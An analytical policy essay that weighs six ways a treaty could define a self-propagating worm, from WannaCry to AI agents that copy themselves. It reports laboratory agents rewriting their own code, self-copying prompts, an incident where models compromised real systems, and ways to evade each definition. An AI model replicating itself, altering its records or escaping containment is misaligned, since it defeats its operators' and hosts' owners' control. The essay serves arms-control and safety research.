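Each copy of WannaCry first tried to contact a web address that nobody had registered, and shut down if it got through. A researcher at the security firm Kryptos Logic registered the address on 12 May 2017, which stopped most of the damage and gave the firm a record of every machine that made contact.

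Kryptos Logic's *WannaCry* (2017) reports contacts from about 727,000 internet addresses over roughly two weeks, whereas the figure widely reported at the time was 200,000 affected systems. The firm estimated that the registered domain had neutralised 14 to 16 million infections, including repeat infections of the same machines.

These figures could be too high or too low. A large organisation may have thousands of machines behind one internet address, while a laptop that moves between networks may appear under several. Attackers also flooded the registered address with traffic, which the firm tried to filter out.

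A more basic problem for a treaty is that the count includes many machines that never infected another. A copy that reached the registered address had run on a new host but then shut down without spreading. The contacts also didn't show which machine had infected which. The 727,000 addresses are therefore evidence only that the worm ran, and its code would be better evidence for an accuser trying to prove self-propagation.

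Analysts also disagreed about why WannaCry contacted the address. MalwareTech's *How to Accidentally Stop a Global Cyber Attacks* (2017), written by the researcher who registered the address, calls the check a badly designed way to avoid analysis. Analysts often run malware on isolated systems that answer every web request, so a reply from an unregistered address would reveal that the malware was being studied.

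The other main theory is that WannaCry's creators wanted an emergency stop. Sophos' *WannaCry Aftershock* considers this less likely but adds that nobody can be certain unless the creators explain it. Virus Bulletin's *The WannaCry kill switch wasn't inserted to make someone a hero* (2017) finds neither theory satisfactory, since the creators should have expected someone to register the address quickly. GovAI calls the kill switch "accidental", which fits the more common view but sounds more certain than the evidence allows.

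Investigators even questioned whether WannaCry was meant to make money. According to CircleID's *Major Flaw in WannaCry Raises Questions* (2017), researchers at the security firm McAfee found that the worm didn't give each victim a unique identifier, which the attackers would have needed to unlock a particular victim's files. WannaCry may have been a botched extortion scheme or something else that looked like one. Recorded Future's *WannaCry Ransomware Analysis* argued that it was a botched scheme by criminals who wanted easy money and hadn't intended such a widespread attack.

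Sources disagree in a similar way about NotPetya, which spread later the same year. GovAI describes it as designed to limit damage to Ukraine. Reinhold and Reuter (2021), who study cyber arms control at the Technical University of Darmstadt, write that its creators built it to cause as much damage as possible. They make the remark in passing, so it deserves less weight than the cases they analysed in detail. But both sources agree that NotPetya spread by itself, and a treaty could rely on that finding without settling what its creators intended.

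### Judging a program by its features

Reinhold and Reuter propose a way to assess malware without guessing its author's intentions. Their model has seven indicators, including how a program spreads, how autonomously it operates and whether a person can control or stop it. Officials would assess each indicator by answering narrower technical questions with "yes", "no", "partially" or "unknown".

The model is meant for export-control authorities, which can demand documents or code before anyone uses a program. To test it, Reinhold and Reuter used technical reports published after incidents involving Stuxnet, TRITON and Emotet. Attackers apparently installed TRITON by hand at a petrochemical plant in Saudi Arabia. Emotet was criminal malware that spread widely by email and across internal networks.

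The model classified Stuxnet and TRITON as cyber weapons but not Emotet, which lacked a specific target and had no means of containing its spread. A ban on self-propagation would cover Emotet but not TRITON, because Emotet spread automatically while people operated TRITON. Drafters could use the model's questions about spread and control but should not adopt its overall classification.

The assessment of Stuxnet also shows how hard it can be to judge an intended limit. Reinhold and Reuter answer "yes" to the question about a kill switch or similar mechanism, but their notes say in one place that Stuxnet had no dedicated kill switch and in another that it had a faulty one. The notes probably differ on whether its stop date counts as a kill switch. A treaty that exempted programs with "a means of stopping" would raise the same problem, so it should name the mechanisms it accepts.

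Such an exemption might also get little use. Reinhold and Reuter note that malware developers rarely include kill switches, because defenders can find them fairly easily.

They acknowledge that their model can't provide "sharp edges" and is best used case by case. It would therefore suit a panel of technical advisers better than the text of a treaty.

### What changes with AI agents

Investigators could calculate what a machine infected with Witty would do next from the worm's code and a single packet. The code of the Toronto laboratory worm would show them how the agent requested a plan from its model, but not which plan it received, because Guan and colleagues describe attack logic that the model generated as the worm ran. Running a captured copy again might lead to different choices, particularly if defenders had since changed the network, so a rerun could show that the agent was able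 to choose host C but not that it had done so.

An investigator might not find the model either. At the start of the Toronto experiments, the model's answers came from machines outside the test network, which stood in for hosts that the worm had already taken over. In a similar real outbreak, a company could copy the disk of every infected machine it owned and still not have the model that made the worm's decisions. Reinhold and Reuter's question about autonomy would also need to change, because it contrasts control by people with decisions made by "built-in rules", and an agent's choices may fit neither description.

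If the worm used a hosted model, the provider's logs would probably be the best record of its decisions, as in the campaign that Anthropic reported in November 2025. Those logs would belong to one company in one country. If that country was the accused, its government might stop the company from sharing them. If it was the accuser, the accused country could call the logs incomplete or fabricated. A treaty could require providers to preserve relevant logs and give outside experts access to them, although companies would have reasonable concerns about their customers' privacy.

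With an open-weight model, investigators may have no provider to ask. The weights would not necessarily show what the worm was for, since Guan and colleagues used a publicly available model without altering it. An attacker could also retrain a model so that it attacks certain kinds of system without being told to. Investigators can't read that purpose from the weights as they might from ordinary code. They would have to test how the model behaved, and the accused could dispute the tests.

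The agent's own records may be unreliable too, since the Toronto agents sometimes rewrote their own code. The researchers kept the controls that contained the worm outside the virtual machines, where the agents couldn't reach them. It makes sense to collect evidence outside the machines too, since records from network equipment, or from the software that runs a virtual machine, are harder for an agent to alter than a log on the infected host.

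In other ways, AI agents may leave better evidence than older worms. Each Toronto agent kept a written memory of its current target, the weakness it suspected, its task and the commands it had tried. If investigators recovered that memory from host B, they might find a record of why the agent had picked host C. Parent agents also passed new copies information about which targets remained, which could help establish descent. But the agents condensed older notes to make room for new ones, so details of their early decisions might be lost.

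Evidence of the operator's purpose might survive more often than evidence of a particular choice by an agent. In the experiments by Air and colleagues, the agent installed the harness and a copy of its prompt on the compromised host. A worm built this way would leave its operator's instructions on many machines, while each agent's memory might exist on only one.

Prompts can be misleading, as they were in Anthropic's case, and a government could write "authorised test" at the top of its worm's instructions. An agent's stated reasons are also imperfect evidence, because a model's written reasoning doesn't always reflect how it reached its answer. Investigators should compare both with what the agent did.

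Copying a large model also leaves evidence in network traffic. The Witty worm was 675 bytes, while the model that Air and colleagues' agents copied was 119 gigabytes, which would take about 16 minutes to transfer at a full gigabit per second. Even if the attacker encrypted the transfer, network records could show its size, its timing and the two machines involved. This evidence would not exist if the agents copied only the harness.

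The Hacker News lists other signs that the Toronto worm left, such as AI models running on machines where nobody expected them and network activity on unusual ports. These signs would help investigators find infected hosts but wouldn't show who had chosen those hosts.

Consent is usually easier to establish, because investigators can ask the machine's owner. They may get no useful answer if nobody manages the machine, and Kryptos Logic suspected that many of the machines WannaCry infected were unmanaged. If a government owns the machine and says it was testing its defences, that answer may be self-serving.

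As with PromptLock, investigators couldn't tell from the files alone whether the Toronto experiments had permission. The proof was the university's oversight of the project and the team's containment arrangements.

The researchers added a cryptographic check to keep the agent from accidentally running outside the test network. Finding such a check in a sample would be good evidence that the developer had meant to confine the worm. Its absence would prove less, because someone who stole the worm could remove it. Soon after the WannaCry outbreak began, samples appeared that contacted different kill-switch addresses, and Kryptos Logic thought that someone with basic skills had edited the original.

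### Which questions investigators can answer

The table's ratings for ordinary worms are based on the cases above, which are among the best studied, so they may be optimistic for less prominent outbreaks. The ratings for AI agents are more tentative because they are based on laboratory experiments and centrally directed intrusions.

| Question | Ordinary worm | AI agent | Evidence needed | Who holds it |
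|---|---|---|---|---|
| Did something run on a new host? | Usually | Usually | A running program, traces of one on the disk or in memory, or traffic that it sent | The host's owner, network operators and security firms |
| Did that host cause further compromises? | Sometimes | Sometimes | Matching records from both hosts, or a list of earlier infections inside the samples | The owners of both hosts, network operators and security firms |
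| Who or what chose each target? | Usually, from the code | Rarely, unless the agent's memory or the model's logs survive | Captured code, the agent's memory, the model's logs and the command server's records | Victims, security firms, the AI provider and the attacker |
| Did the host's owner consent? | Usually | Usually, except when a government claims that it was running a test | The owner's statement, contracts, and approvals that predate the test | The owner and whoever ran the test |
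| What was the purpose, including any intended limit? | Rarely in full | Sometimes, if the prompt survives and matches what the agent did | Code that selects targets or causes damage, stop mechanisms, prompts and the operator's orders | Victims and security firms for the program; the attacker for the orders |

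## Six candidate definitions applied to the same cases

A drafter could base a definition on any one of those five questions. Each of the six definitions below uses a single criterion, which makes it easier to see what that criterion covers and how a developer could avoid it. The definitions are illustrations in treaty style, and no government has proposed them.

1. Code test: "A program self-propagates when it places a copy of its own code on another host and causes that copy to run."
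2. Replica test: "An AI agent self-propagates when it installs a working replica of itself on another host, including its model weights and its harness."
3. Human-choice test: "A program or AI agent self-propagates when it continues to reach further hosts without a human being choosing each one."
4. Generations test: "A program or AI agent self-propagates when a host that it has compromised causes the compromise of another, so that the operation reaches at least two generations."
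5. Purpose test: "A program or AI agent is self-propagating if its maker designed it, or its operator intended it, to spread to hosts without their owners' consent."
6. Any-agent test: "An AI agent self-propagates when it starts another AI agent, of any kind, on a host without the consent of that host's owner."

### Results for eight cases

Seven of the cases are familiar: WannaCry, the Toronto laboratory worm, authorised sub-agents such as managed Devins, the 2025 espionage campaign directed through Claude, the self-copying ClawWorm prompt, Welchia, and a cloud controller that adds copies of a service under load. The eighth is a hypothetical worm that copies its harness from host to host and queries a hosted model from each one. In the table, the Toronto worm and ClawWorm are assumed to have been released on other people's systems, and each agent ClawWorm infected is assumed to have had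 its own host.

| Case | Code | Replica | Human choice | Generations | Purpose | Any agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Classic worm (WannaCry) | Yes | No | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Toronto worm | Yes | Contested | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Worm that queries a hosted model | Yes | No | Yes | Yes | Yes | Contested |
| Remote sub-agents, with consent | Contested | No | Yes | No | No | No |
| Central direction by an AI | No | No | Contested | Contested | Contested | No |
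| Self-copying prompt (ClawWorm) | Contested | No | Yes | Contested | Yes | No |
| Patching worm (Welchia) | Yes | No | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Cloud scaling | No | Contested | Yes | No | No | No |

The replica test doesn't clearly cover any of the eight cases. The human-choice test covers every worm, but it also covers the office sub-agents and the cloud service, because nobody picks each machine in those cases either. Only the generations and purpose tests clearly cover all four worms, conventional and AI-driven, and clearly exclude both lawful activities.

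The Toronto worm passes the replica test only on hosts with a suitable graphics processor, because the other hosts run only the harness. Drafters could count the whole operation as self-propagation once any host holds a complete replica, but an accuser would then have to find such a host.

Whether the worm that queries a hosted model meets the any-agent test depends on where the agent is located. Blycha and colleagues define an AI agent as any system that uses AI to select and take actions towards a goal "without a human approving each action". Their definition doesn't mention the model's location, so a harness on host B would count even if its model runs at a provider. But a government accused of a breach could reply that the agent was at the provider, and that host B held only a program for communicating with it.

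When an office agent starts a sub-agent, it is unclear which software does the copying. A Devin that starts another Devin presumably requests a machine, and the company's platform supplies a fresh installation. If making that request counts as placing a copy, the code test covers ordinary office work. If it doesn't, a worm could avoid the test by having each host's own software do the copying.

Three of the tests give no clear answer on central direction by an AI. The first depends on who chose the targets. In the 2025 campaign, people chose the organisations and Claude chose many of the machines. Guan and colleagues put the human role at four to six critical decisions per campaign, so a person probably did not choose every host in a large network. The generations test depends on what "causes" means. If the intruder reached host C through host B, B caused the compromise in the sense that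 the connection came from there, but nothing on B decided to make it. The purpose test depends on what "spread" means, since the operators meant to extend their access across each network without moving the agent itself.

The self-copying prompt is text, and Zha and Wang stress that this kind of worm needs neither code injection nor a flaw in a network protocol. On an ordinary reading of "code", no code has moved. But an agent that loads a planted instruction at the start of every session follows it much as a computer runs code. A definition of code that included such instructions would also cover a harmless meeting notice that assistants pass along.

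Whether a prompt meets the generations test depends partly on its design. *AgentWorm* (2026), a study of the OpenClaw platform that ClawWorm attacked, describes earlier self-copying prompts as limited to a single hop, such as one forwarded email. Those prompts stopped spreading once the assistant no longer retrieved the poisoned text. A prompt that is stored in an agent's configuration and spreads from there to other agents can reach a second generation. The treaty would still have to state that a host counts as "compromised" when its agent is hijacked, even if nobody broke into the machine.

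In cloud scaling, the controller is usually separate from the copies it starts, so no agent installs a replica of itself. The answer changes if the agent controls the scaling, as in the Shanghai laboratory's tests. A later version of those tests, by Liu and colleagues, adds an automated process that periodically shuts copies down to reclaim resources. An agent that kept replacing them would look more like a worm. Agents that ignore resource quotas are another concern in the same report. A quota is a useful way to express the limits of an owner's consent, since an owner may authorise ten copies but not an eleventh.

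### What each evasion would cost the attacker

Some redesigns would take a system outside a definition but also reduce the danger that nobody could stop the system. A treaty that led attackers to choose these redesigns would have achieved part of its purpose.

The code test is the easiest to evade. An agent can write fresh code at every hop, though this makes it slower and less reliable. In the Toronto experiments, malformed attack code caused about two-thirds of failed exploits, and an agent that rebuilt its whole harness each time would presumably make more mistakes. Better models will reduce these drawbacks. Fresh code also makes the agent harder to detect, and the agent remains dangerous, so a ban based on this test would give attackers another reason to build worms that are hard to recognise.

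An attacker can evade the replica test by keeping the model in one central place and sending out only the harness. This avoids a large transfer of weights, but it makes the worm slower and more fragile. Guan and colleagues report that each target required hundreds of requests to the model, and that their worm took about five days to reach half the network even with a shared pool of processors. They acknowledge that a worm starting from one suitable machine could face a bottleneck. The worm would also depend on a single model that defenders could disconnect, so evading the test this way would make it much less dangerous.

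A middle course that gives up less is to install the full payload only on machines with the resources for it, such as an idle cluster of processors, and to leave loaders of a few kilobytes elsewhere. Dubber and Lazar point out that existing malware often does this. A worm built this way would still meet the replica test on a few hosts, but investigators might never examine them. Dubber and Lazar also cite thefts of hundreds of gigabytes that victims failed to notice in time, so an attacker may gain less stealth from leaving the weights behind than their size suggests.

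The obvious way to evade the human-choice test is nominal approval. An officer could sign a list of 10,000 hosts before release with almost no effort, leaving the worm as dangerous as before. Approving each hop separately, at 30 seconds a host, would take about 83 hours for the same list, and each copy would need a connection to receive the officer's answer, which defenders could trace or cut. If the officer really considered each request, the worm would stop spreading when the approvals stopped, and most of the danger of losing control of it would be removed. A treaty could disregard approvals given faster than a person could read the request, but the operator would hold the records of when they were given.

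An attacker can evade the generations test by having a server launch each hop, and the attack can still be effective. Guan and colleagues cite two AI systems that moved through networks without replicating themselves. Incalmo succeeded in 37 of 40 test environments, and ARTEMIS outperformed nine of ten professional security testers on a live company network.

The attacker loses stealth and resilience. Every infected host can lead investigators to the server, and seizing it ends the spread. Spare servers help, but each is another machine to hide. If the server could also move itself to new victims when defenders closed in, the attacker would regain resilience, but the server would then be propagating and the generations test would apply to it. This evasion therefore removes much of the danger of an unstoppable outbreak, but not the danger of a large, competently run attack, which a hospital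 might reasonably consider more important.

An operator can evade the purpose test by giving each successor a different task. One agent might be told to check a company's backups and the next to restore a service on another machine, and neither would be told to spread. Dividing the work would slow the worm somewhat, since information can get lost at every handover, but a captured prompt would look innocent and the worm would be as hard to stop as before.

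The purpose test also misses spread that nobody planned. Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026) reports that Anthropic told Claude it was in a simulation without internet access, but the test environment was connected because of a misunderstanding with a partner. The models treated real systems as part of the exercise. If one of those agents had copied itself to outsiders' machines, nobody would have designed or intended it to do so. Air and colleagues treat replication on an agent's own initiative as a separate threat from worms that people release deliberately, and a definition based on human purpose covers only the second.

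The any-agent test already covers successors with different tasks, so an attacker trying to evade it would avoid starting any agent. The attacker could use a small conventional program to carry out commands from a model elsewhere, though relying on a central model would make the attack less resilient. Or the attacker could take over agents already running on the victims' machines. This is stealthier, but the attack could spread only to hosts that have such agents, and the text used to take them over tends to become less effective as agents reword it. Neither method makes the attack safe, and the second could still let it spread without central control.

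### Over-breadth and evidence

The code and replica tests are the easiest to check, but there is a strong reason to reject them: a serious attacker would know how to evade them with little effort.

The human-choice test would need a consent requirement to exclude office software and cloud services. It would still depend on records that the accused government holds, and negotiators have found the underlying idea hard to define. According to SIPRI, "context-appropriate human control and judgement" was one of two themes that received particular attention in the 2025 autonomous-weapons talks.

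The any-agent test is also too broad, though it doesn't cover lawful businesses. It covers an intelligence service that places one agent on one foreign server and leaves it there. The major cyber powers are unlikely to sign a treaty that extends a ban on worms to a growing part of espionage, though some people would welcome one. The test would also miss every worm that doesn't use AI.

The purpose test focuses on the right thing, but purpose is hard to prove. Kaminska, Broeders and Cristiano (2021) are more optimistic than most about proving it. In *Limiting Viral Spread*, they compare NotPetya with Stuxnet and argue that forensic analysis after an incident can show victims and third parties whether an operation's designer followed a norm. That seems right for limits written into code, such as Stuxnet's check for particular equipment, but less convincing for limits that may exist only in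 the designer's mind, as the continuing disagreement about NotPetya suggests.

One rival criterion is based on control rather than copying or purpose. *Assessing Irresponsibility in Cyber Operations* (2025), by the European think tank Interface, lists seven "red flags" for state-backed operations. The last is a lack or loss of control, and its leading technical example is a worm without an effective safeguard such as a reliable kill switch. This criterion comes closer to the danger than any of the six tests, but like the termination principle in the *Global Call for AI Red Lines*, it depends on an operator's claim to have a working switch. Interface also counts the indiscriminate compromise of thousands of devices as a loss of control, whether or not a worm did it. That breadth suits the paper's aim of helping governments decide when to respond firmly, but the criterion would not distinguish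 a worm from a botnet that one server had assembled.

The generations test has the best balance. The main way to evade it requires the attacker to give up something important, and an accuser needs to prove only one onward compromise, not the whole tree. Black and colleagues already use a similar test, the "Recursive Replication" task, in which they examine whether an agent can deploy a copy across a network of machines and whether that copy can then do the same. The weakness of the generations test is that it also covers ordinary lateral movement.

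Adding consent to the definition separates worms from authorised software, but a login record is not enough to establish consent. Blycha and colleagues observe that current technical protocols can show that an agent had authorisation to act, but not whether anyone validly granted it. A worm using a stolen password leaves the same record as a technician authorised to use that password, so investigators need the owner to confirm consent.

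### A combined clause, line by line

The clause below starts with the generations test and fills the gaps revealed by the other five definitions. Square brackets mark wording that negotiators would have to settle.

> 1. No Party shall conduct an operation in which an AI agent [or other program] that has reached one host causes itself or a successor to run on another host, whether directly or through other hosts.

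This definition sets the core test at two generations and applies to what an operation did, not what a weapon could do. Without the words "through other hosts", an attacker could rent a machine between each pair of victims and argue that no victim's host infected another. The words in brackets determine whether the definition covers WannaCry and Welchia. Excluding these worms would let states keep their conventional worms but require an accuser to prove that a model was involved.

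> 2. A successor is anything that an earlier agent or program causes to run and that has the means to continue the spread, whatever its code, model or task. An agent runs on a host if its harness runs there, even if its model runs elsewhere. Causing an agent already on a host to continue the spread counts as starting one.

The first sentence deals with rewritten code and changed tasks. It also excludes a program that an agent leaves behind only to record passwords, since that program can't spread further. The second sentence covers the Toronto worm's smaller hosts and any worm that uses a hosted model. The third covers self-copying prompts if they reach agents on different hosts.

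> 3. Paragraph 1 applies if neither host's owner has consented to the spread. A government's permission is not consent unless the government owns the host. Consent to install software is not consent to a hidden function that spreads the software.

The clause excludes Managed Devins, cloud scaling and a researcher's closed network. It applies only when neither owner has consented, so an agent that escapes from a laboratory to one outside machine doesn't put a state in breach until it spreads again from there. This leaves a small margin for accidents. The clause's last sentence covers worms like Shai-Hulud, which spread in packages that people had chosen to install.

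> 4. If records from both hosts show the agent or program passing from one to the other, the expert panel shall presume that paragraph 1 applies. The Party responsible for the operation may rebut this presumption with logs showing that an operator or server outside the compromised hosts selected and launched each hop, and that stopping that operator or server would have stopped the spread. Parties shall keep such logs for [two years] and shall not interfere with one another's means of verification.

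Victims' machines may not show whether a chain of break-ins was a worm or lateral movement, so this paragraph puts the burden of proof on the attacker, who usually holds the missing evidence. The presumption covers only the kind of operation. To prevent any government from being called on to explain any worm, an accuser would first have to establish by other means which state was responsible.

A state could meet this burden for an attack like the 2025 campaign if its records were complete. It could not meet it for a worm that used a hosted model to choose its targets, because the copies on the hosts would have launched the hops. It might meet it for an attack in which a server automatically approved every hop, if shutting down the server would have ended the outbreak. This is deliberate, because defenders can stop such an attack by shutting down the server.

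The rule on verification has precedents. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a draft treaty with a commentary, notes that many arms-control agreements forbid interference with the other side's technical means of verification. For worms, interference might include blocking infected machines from contacting a server that investigators were using to count them. A government would need an exception for blocking traffic to protect its own networks.

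> 5. Paragraph 1 does not apply to testing on a closed network if every owner consented in writing beforehand and the agent is confined by controls outside its reach. If an agent escapes despite those controls, the panel shall treat the spread as an accident, provided that the Party reports it within [24 hours] and helps to stop it.

Consent already protects most research, so this paragraph mainly sets out what testers must be able to show afterwards. Guan and colleagues recommend independent review of containment plans, with minimum requirements for isolation, monitoring and kill switches, and an annex could adopt such a list. The accident rule gives a laboratory a reason to report an escape at once. If agents had spread from the test that Axios described, the rule would not have excused it, because the network was not closed. If a lenient drafter extended the rule to honest mistakes of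 that kind, a dishonest government could also claim that it had believed it was running a simulation.

> 6. An annex shall specify the parts of a harness, the records that paragraph 4 requires and the controls that paragraph 5 requires. The panel may propose changes, which take effect after 90 days unless [one-third] of the Parties object. The annex may not alter paragraphs 1 to 5.

The time limit follows the Chemical Weapons Convention, but here a single state could not hold up a change. States should find this easier to accept because the core test is kept out of the annex. This also means the panel could not use a technical update to bring centrally directed operations under the ban.

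### Objections to the clause

The most serious objection is that no state would use the rebuttal. To prove that it ran a break-in from a server, a government would have to admit to the break-in. Its logs might also identify the server, the methods and other victims, so clearing itself of releasing a worm against one country could expose an operation against another. *Treaty-Following AI* describes a general "security-transparency tradeoff" in monitoring AI agreements, and this is an acute form of it. Many governments would prefer to stay silent and accept the presumption. Others could then infer little from the silence, because a state hiding a worm and a state hiding an ordinary spying operation would both stay silent.

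The accused state could reduce the problem by showing its logs only to a confidential panel of neutral experts. The logs might cover only the hours and networks in dispute, with machine addresses shortened to identify only a network. But the details a state would most want to remove, such as the commands it sent to each host, are the ones that show who launched each hop. Connection records alone could show that a server was in contact with host B when B attacked host C, but they wouldn't prove that the server ordered the attack, because a worm's copies might contact a server too.

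Rival states have accepted intrusive checks before. According to the same draft treaty on superintelligence, verification of START I, the nuclear arms treaty that the United States and the Soviet Union signed in 1991, included hundreds of on-site inspections in the first few years. The comparison is limited because a hidden server may be useless once another government knows its address, while a missile still works after an inspector has counted it.

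Logs can also be false or incomplete. Cryptographic signatures can show that nobody altered a record after it was made, but not that the record is complete. A government could run its worm from machines outside the logging system, or hand the work to a criminal group and present its own logs, which would show no breach. An accuser could also invent records, particularly if it owned both hosts. The panel would do better to require matching evidence from a network operator or another country before it applied the presumption, although some real breaches would then go unproved.

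Lawyers may object in principle to reversing the burden of proof, because a state whose agents kept poor records could lose a case about an operation it had in fact directed centrally. The usual answer is that the clause gives states notice that if they run AI agents inside other countries' networks, they can either keep logs or accept the risk. That answer is reasonable for a careful military, but less fair to a state with few resources or one whose agent acted without orders and altered its own logs.

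Smaller countries have a different complaint, that exempting central direction leaves the strongest cyber powers free to break into thousands of machines as long as they do it from a server. A state without the staff or infrastructure for such campaigns might see a worm as its only comparable weapon. Dubber and Lazar similarly expect smaller powers to be attracted to a cyber "dead hand", an automated system that would retaliate even if the government had been destroyed, as a deterrent. The exemption is hard to defend as fair, but there is a practical case for it, since the powers that a worm treaty most needs would probably refuse to give up both worms and centrally directed attacks.

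The clause also applies late, because no breach occurs until a second generation exists. By the time investigators have matched records from two hosts, the worm may have reached many more. A ban on building such agents could apply earlier, but only if states opened their weapons to inspection. A treaty could also require a state to warn other governments as soon as it learned that one of its agents was spreading, without first deciding whether anyone had broken the rule.
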